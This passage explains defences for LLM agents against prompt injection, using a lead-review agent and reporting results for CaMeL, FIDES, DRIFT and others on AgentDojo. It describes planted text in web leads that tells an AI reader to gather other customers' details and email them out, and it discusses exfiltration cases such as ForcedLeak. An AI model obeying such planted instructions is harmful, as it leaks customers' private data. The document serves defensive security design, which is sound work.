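Ordinary code that checks who owns an order still works when a dishonest ticket has misled the model. The same idea can be applied to a whole agent. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) aim to ensure that untrusted input cannot trigger a harmful action once an agent has read it. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can meet this standard, so each of their designs limits what the agent can do.

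The manufacturer's review of new leads shows the drawbacks of each design. Every morning, an agent goes through the night's web leads, assigns each one to a salesperson by industry and budget, and emails the buyer an acknowledgement. It can search the CRM, assign leads and send email. In one lead's description, the writer says they build garden gates and have about $30,000 a year to spend on hinges. In another, the writer tells any AI system reading it to collect other customers' details and email them to the writer.

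### Withholding text by author

The surest protection is never to show the agent outside text. GitHub, the code-hosting service, does this in Agentic Workflows, its system for running agents on software projects. A public project has much the same problem as a contact form, because anyone can open an *issue*, a post that reports a fault or asks for a change.

GitHub filters items by their author and by whether the project has since accepted them. From most to least trusted, the levels are:

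- *merged*, for changes accepted into the project's main code;
- *approved*, for content from the project's owners, members and collaborators;
- *unapproved*, for content from outside contributors, including first-time ones;
- *none*, for content from people with no history on the project;
- *blocked*, for content from accounts that the project has banned.

The project sets a minimum level. When the agent requests a list of issues, a gateway removes everything below that level before the model sees the list. The gateway logs each removal with the author and the reason. An attacker gains nothing by rewording the text, because the decision depends on who wrote it.

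As of May 2026, public projects had a default minimum of *approved*. Private projects had no automatic filter, and the system counted everything in them as approved. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* lists two other limits. If an attacker takes over a maintainer's account, the filter accepts whatever the attacker posts from it. The filter also doesn't stop an agent from copying private data from one project to another.

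In the lead review, the filter would remove every web lead and leave the agent with nothing to do. The filter suits jobs that don't need strangers' text, such as a sales forecast based on salespeople's notes. GitHub's own advice reflects this by suggesting a lower minimum for agents that sort community posts, and none for spam detection, as long as someone reviews the results before they take effect.

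A CRM could instead withhold individual fields from the agent, such as the description when the agent only has to count leads by region. The server has to check the region against a fixed list, since an attacker can bypass the form's menu and submit any text.

GitHub also lets a maintainer admit an outsider's issue by adding a label such as "human-reviewed". The outsider can normally still edit the issue afterwards, and GitHub's documentation of the filter doesn't describe any rule that cancels the label after an edit. A CRM vendor that copies the idea would need to add such a rule.

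### Only the submitter's own data

Planted text is much less dangerous if the agent can access only the data of whoever planted it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply this to a furniture retailer's support chatbot, which can file returns and cancel orders. A customer might prompt it to return somebody else's order. The retailer can require customers to enter their credentials before such an action, or block the chatbot from other customers' data for the whole session.

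In that example, the attacker is the person chatting. In the lead review, the agent's user is an honest salesperson with wide access, so the software has to limit access by record rather than by user. It could start a fresh run for each lead, with a database connection that can read only that lead. The software would take the lead's number from its own queue, and the model couldn't change it. The agent might still obey the planted description, but its search for other customers would find nothing. ForcedLeak, PipeLeak and SalesBleed all used a planted lead to collect other people's records, and with this limit they could have collected only the attacker's own enquiry.

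The agent also shouldn't have access to some information about the submitter. A salesperson may have noted that a buyer would probably accept a 10% price rise, and the agent shouldn't be able to repeat that to the buyer. Matching leads to existing customers is also risky. If the software opens a customer's account because the form names that company, an attacker can type in the manufacturer's largest customer and gain access to its order history. The match should depend on something harder to fake, such as a login.

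The main drawback is that the agent can no longer compare leads, so it can't rank them, spot duplicates or look up what similar buyers ordered. Ordinary code can do some of this afterwards. The limit also doesn't restrict tools that write data or send messages. An agent confined to one lead could still post a phishing message in Slack if it has a Slack action.

### Removing tools after the agent reads outside text

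Another design lets the agent read everything but restricts its tools once an outsider's text enters the conversation. Software sets a flag at that point, then refuses any call that changes a record or sends a message, or holds the call until a person approves it. The flag has to stay on as long as the text stays in the conversation, because the query results that Einstein kept unread could take effect several turns later.

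Under this rule, the agent could read the descriptions and tell the salesperson whom to call, but the salesperson would have to assign the leads. The rule barely limits an agent that only gives advice, as long as its replies can't load images or links from unknown sites.

The rule makes an agent much less useful for tasks that require acting on what it reads. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, a paper by Microsoft researchers, tested a strict version on AgentDojo with an agent running GPT-4o. Blocking consequential tool calls after untrusted data had entered the conversation reduced successful attacks from 152 to zero, but it also reduced the completion of ordinary tasks from about 84% to 42%, averaged over the benchmark's four kinds of work.

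GitHub uses a milder version, which delays changes instead of forbidding them. The agent can read directly, but its changes go into a holding area called SafeOutputs. After the agent finishes, ordinary code checks them, for instance by limiting how many code changes the agent may propose and removing any access tokens. According to GitHub's *Example*, a workflow must declare in advance each kind of change it may make, and the system blocks the rest. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) lists "stage and vet all writes" among the system's four security principles.

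This would work well for the lead review. The agent would propose its assignments and emails, and code would accept an assignment only if the lead arrived last night and the salesperson is on the team. Each lead would get one acknowledgement, from a standard template, sent to its own address. Checking the whole batch would also expose odd totals, such as 400 changes on a morning with 30 new leads. But the code can't check why the agent chose a particular salesperson, so planted text could still make the agent assign a lead to the wrong one.

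### A reader without tools

The agent needs only a few facts from the description to assign a lead. A *quarantined reader*, a separate model call with no tools, can extract them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues credit this split between a model that reads and a model that acts to Willison, who called it the dual LLM pattern.

In the lead review, it would work like this:

1. The software sends one description to the reader and asks for the industry, the budget band and a reply address.
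2. Ordinary code accepts the industry only if it is one of 12 on a list, the budget band only if it is one of five, and the address only if its format is valid. It replaces any other answer with "unknown".
3. The agent with tools receives the accepted values and the lead's number, and uses them to assign the lead and choose an acknowledgement.
4. The salesperson reads the original description on the lead's page, where the CRM displays it as plain text.

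| Item | What the reader does | What the agent with tools receives | What the salesperson sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | Reads all of it | Nothing | The full text, without live links or images |
| Industry | Picks one of 12 | The value picked | The value picked |
| Budget band | Picks one of five | The value picked | The value picked |
| Reply address | Copies it from the description | A reference to it | The address |

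The reader may well obey the planted description, but it has no customer data to reveal and no tool to call, and the code throws away any answer that isn't on the lists. Each description needs its own call, because otherwise a planted lead could change the values assigned to other leads. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe this as a *map-reduce* pattern, in which a malicious document can affect only its own result. Separate calls would also have split up the four parts of Zenity's Prompt Mines instruction.

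An attacker can still lie by choosing any of the 60 combinations of industry and budget that the lists allow. They might claim the largest budget to get a call sooner, or submit 500 such leads to waste a week of the sales team's time. Neither requires prompt injection, since a false but ordinary description would have the same effect. As with an automatic lead score, no one should get a discount based on these values alone.

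The reply address is the weakest part of the design. The text before the @ sign can hold up to 64 characters, enough for a short instruction, so the agent should receive only a reference, such as "reply address of lead 4172", and the email tool should fill in the address itself. A valid format also doesn't show who owns the address, so an attacker could enter someone else's to have the company send them unwanted mail. Limiting the number of messages per address would keep this to a nuisance.

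The design adds a model call for each lead and loses detail, so the agent can't mention garden gates in its acknowledgement or notice that a buyer needs delivery by Friday. The company could add an "urgent" field with the values yes and no, but attackers could lie in that field too. The design is probably still worth using for the lead review, because a salesperson will read the description before calling.

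### Fixing the plan before reading

A company can also have the agent choose all its steps before it opens any outside text. In Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' example, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss. The assistant commits to reading the calendar and then emailing the boss's address. A planted calendar entry can't add a step or change the recipient, but it can change the email's contents.

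A plan for the lead review could be a short program:

```
for lead in new_leads(today):
    facts = reader(lead.description)
    assign(lead.id, salesperson_for(facts))
    send_template(lead.id, "acknowledgement")
```

The program contains no search for other customers, so a planted description can't cause one.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) gives an idea of how much protection this offers. Garby and colleagues examined 144 combinations of a task and an attack in AgentDojo's banking tests. In 97, the attack needed a tool call or file that a plan for the task would never include. In the other 47, the plan already contained what the attacker needed, such as a payment. The manufacturer's plan includes an email step, so that step still needs limits on what it can send and to whom.

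A plan can also leave the choice of tools to outside text. In two of Garby and colleagues' runs, the user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The agent wrote a program with a branch for every tool, and the file's contents determined which branches ran. The attacker therefore controlled what the program did, even though the program itself never changed.

A fixed plan limits an agent more when the next step often depends on what a text says. Microsoft found this dependence in 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks and 10% of its travel tasks, but in about 43% of its Slack tasks and 44% of its banking tasks. Le and colleagues tested DRIFT, a defence that also keeps outside text from steering the agent's plan. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, it lowered the completion of ordinary AgentDojo tasks only from 89.7% to 86.6%, but on another benchmark, AgentDyn, completion fell from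 73.3% to 28.3%. A company should therefore test such a defence on its own tasks before relying on published results.

### Checking labels at each tool call

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, combines a fixed plan and a quarantined reader with labels on the data. *CaMeLoT* (2026), an extension of CaMeL, explains how the parts fit together. One model receives only the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. A second model, without tools, extracts values from outside text. An *interpreter*, ordinary software, runs the program, makes the tool calls and labels every value. An injection that reaches the second model can change a value but can't pass instructions to the first model.

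The labels matter because an attacker can do harm just by changing a value. If a program sends a payment to an account number taken from an email, the attacker only has to change that number. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels on the inputs against that tool's policy, and it can refuse a payment to an account number that came from outside.

Microsoft's FIDES, also from 2025, lets the agent work one step at a time. When a tool returns a lead, the agent sees the trusted fields and a placeholder in place of the description. The agent can pass the placeholder to another tool or to a quarantined reader. It can also open the placeholder and read the text, but the conversation then becomes untrusted. The software then blocks the consequential calls that its policy allows only in trusted conversations.

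FIDES labels can also record what kind of value the reader returned. A yes or no carries far less information than a sentence, so a policy can let a yes-or-no answer based on outside text influence an action but block a full sentence. Microsoft's researchers left this feature out of their AgentDojo tests because most of the tasks didn't need it.

Integrity labels follow the propagation rule. Confidentiality labels list who may read each piece of data, so when a text combines two sources, only people who may read both may read the result:

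readers(result) = readers(source 1) ∩ readers(source 2)

The software sends a message only if every recipient is on that list:

recipients ⊆ readers(message)

Suppose the manufacturer's agent drafts a reply that combines a buyer's description with another customer's order history. The buyer and the sales team may read the description, but only the sales team may read the order history, so only the sales team may read the reply. The software blocks the agent from sending it to the buyer, whatever caused the agent to write it.

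These checks depend on accurate tracking, and Garby and colleagues found two gaps in CaMeL's. The first is that CaMeL marks a variable as secret when a program changes it because of a secret, but not when the secret causes the program to leave it alone, even though the unchanged value also reveals something. The second is in the ordinary code that retries a failed program. Each attempt can reveal one bit of a secret through whether the policy blocks it, and repeated attempts can reveal the whole secret. An attacker would probably struggle to exploit either gap with a planted lead, because CaMeL writes its program before it reads any outside text. But the gaps are a reason to test the tracking software as carefully as the policies.

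### What the checks cost

The table shows Microsoft's results for GPT-4o on AgentDojo. The task columns give the percentage of ordinary tasks completed without an attack, and the last column counts successful attacks in separate tests.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 152 |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 0 |
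| FIDES, checks off | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 21 |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 0 |

With its checks on, FIDES completed about 50% of tasks on average. An ordinary agent completed 42% with label checks and 84% without them. FIDES failed some tasks because GPT-4o sometimes confused placeholders with one another. Switching to a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, raised FIDES's travel score from 41% to 68%, so the checks may well prevent fewer tasks from being completed with current models.

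Microsoft's researchers inspected the attacks that AgentDojo had recorded as successful and removed those they considered misjudged, including attacks that only altered the wording of a text. The zeros therefore mean that no attack got past the policies, but a planted email could still have distorted a summary.

Reports differ on how much CaMeL reduces an agent's ability to complete tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which studies CaMeL with several cooperating agents, describes the loss on AgentDojo as "comparatively modest". Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the banking tasks alone and found a large loss. With the policy checks on, it completed 18 of 48 attempts (37.5%), about half of what it completed with them off. In the runs that finished, the checks blocked every attack. Both findings can be true because many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and act on it, which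 the checks restrict.

*ToolFence* (2026) also found CaMeL significantly slower than simple filters, partly because it writes long programs. The delay would hardly matter for a lead review that runs overnight, but it would annoy a salesperson waiting for an answer.

Garby and colleagues built their own agent, RANDORI, to recover some of the lost tasks. Its plan can let a later step use a particular outside value, but only if the plan says so before the agent reads anything. RANDORI completed about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL with its checks on, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to read a file and pay the bill in it, and the attacker had replaced the file. RANDORI had correctly labeled the file as outside text, but the user's request required the agent to trust it. The manufacturer would create the same problem by telling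 its agent to do whatever each lead asks.

### Rules learned from earlier attacks

Le and colleagues' Self-Evolving Defense, from September 2026, largely avoids this drawback by giving the agent written rules. After each task, a model reviews the transcript for harm. If it finds any, the system writes a rule describing what to look for and how to respond. Before a later task, the system adds up to three relevant rules to the prompt, along with more general rules that cover them.

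On AgentDojo, this cut the attack success rate against DeepSeek V4 Flash from 49.0% to 0.42%, while the agent completed 89.7% of ordinary tasks. On simulated CRM tasks, completion barely changed, from 87.1% to 86.6%, whereas SafeHarbor, a defence that retrieves safety rules from a fixed memory, reduced it to 39.4%.

That is a much better record on ordinary work than the label checks have, but the protection depends on the model following a rule in its prompt, which it may fail to do. More than a fifth of the indirect CRM attacks on DeepSeek V4 Flash still worked. The defence also learned from attacks earlier in the same benchmark, which probably resembled the later ones. Le and colleagues' tests with adaptive attackers covered only jailbreaks.

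The system also chooses its rules by comparing them with the user's request, before the agent has read any record. A request like "Review the new leads" gives it little information about what a planted lead might contain. The rules may be most useful to the company's programmers, who can turn a learned rule, such as not emailing one customer's details to another, into a check that the model can't bypass.

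### Support requests in free text

The lead review is a fairly easy case because a few fixed values are enough to assign a lead, but a support agent often needs the customer's own words. A short list of values couldn't hold everything in a message where a customer says a box of hinges arrived bent, asks for replacements at a new address and wants to know whether the warranty covers the screws.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest two designs for their furniture chatbot. In the first, the chatbot matches each message to a list of permitted requests and runs the closest one. This is safe if every request on the list is safe, but it turns away honest customers whose requests the developers didn't foresee. In the second, a model turns the message into a database query, and the software removes the message from the context before a model writes the reply. An instruction in the message can't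 affect the wording of the reply, but the reply may miss what the customer was asking.

The manufacturer could instead separate answering tickets from acting on them. One model would read the whole ticket and draft the reply. It would have no tools, and apart from the ticket it could see only public product information and the customer's own orders. Code would send the reply to the address on the customer's account. A dishonest customer could manipulate the reply, but only they would receive it. They could still publish a screenshot of something embarrassing, and the draft might promise a refund that the manufacturer never approved, so the manufacturer should check replies that mention money.

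A quarantined reader would choose an action, such as "replace item", from a list and return the order number. Code would check ownership and limits as it does for a refund, and a new delivery address would need its own confirmation.

There may be no record of whether the hinges really arrived bent. The manufacturer can ask for a photograph, or it can limit free replacements and accept some fraud below that limit. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian object that isolating an agent from all outside content would also make it ignore a genuine approval. Code that looks up approvals in the company's records would largely avoid this problem.

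### When staff approve by habit

Requiring a person to approve each action may not cover what the other designs leave open, because the person is unlikely to read a rare malicious request closely. Suppose the manufacturer receives 120 leads a day, and a salesperson has to approve one assignment and one email for each. That makes 240 approvals a day, or an hour's work at 15 seconds each. If one request in 5,000 is malicious, the salesperson will see one about once a month, after thousands of harmless ones.

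Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions, and that actions are harder to review by voice than in text. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how often staff approve an agent's actions out of habit, so a company can't assume that approval stops a known share of attacks.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, try to reduce the number of approvals an agent needs. They argue that earlier tests were unfair to label checks because they compared a protected agent that got no human help with an unprotected one that, in practice, would need somebody to approve its consequential actions. With labels, software has to ask for approval only for actions it can't show to be safe. On AgentDojo, basic label checks cut the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing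 the number of tasks completed.

Their own agent, PRUDENTIA, builds on FIDES and takes the policies into account when it plans. It completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES without human help, and cut the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.9. These counts assume that a person would approve every request on a task the agent went on to complete. They measure how often the agent interrupts people, not whether those people would notice an attack.

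PRUDENTIA can also have a person endorse a text once, instead of approving each action that follows from it. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. This saves time, but it makes a mistake more serious. A person who overlooks an instruction hidden among the ten items has cleared the agent to act on it. They might have noticed a separate approval request for emailing the customer list. Kolluri and colleagues don't offer a similar blanket permission to share private data, because whether sharing is appropriate depends too much on the situation.

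Fewer and clearer approval requests would help more than reminders to be careful. With the quarantined reader and standard templates, the agent could review most leads without asking for approval, and the salesperson would see a request only for something unusual, such as a change to an existing customer's record. The manufacturer could also test its staff by occasionally inserting a harmless request that they ought to refuse, much as companies send employees fake phishing emails. If most people approve it, the manufacturer should replace that approval step with a fixed limit in code.
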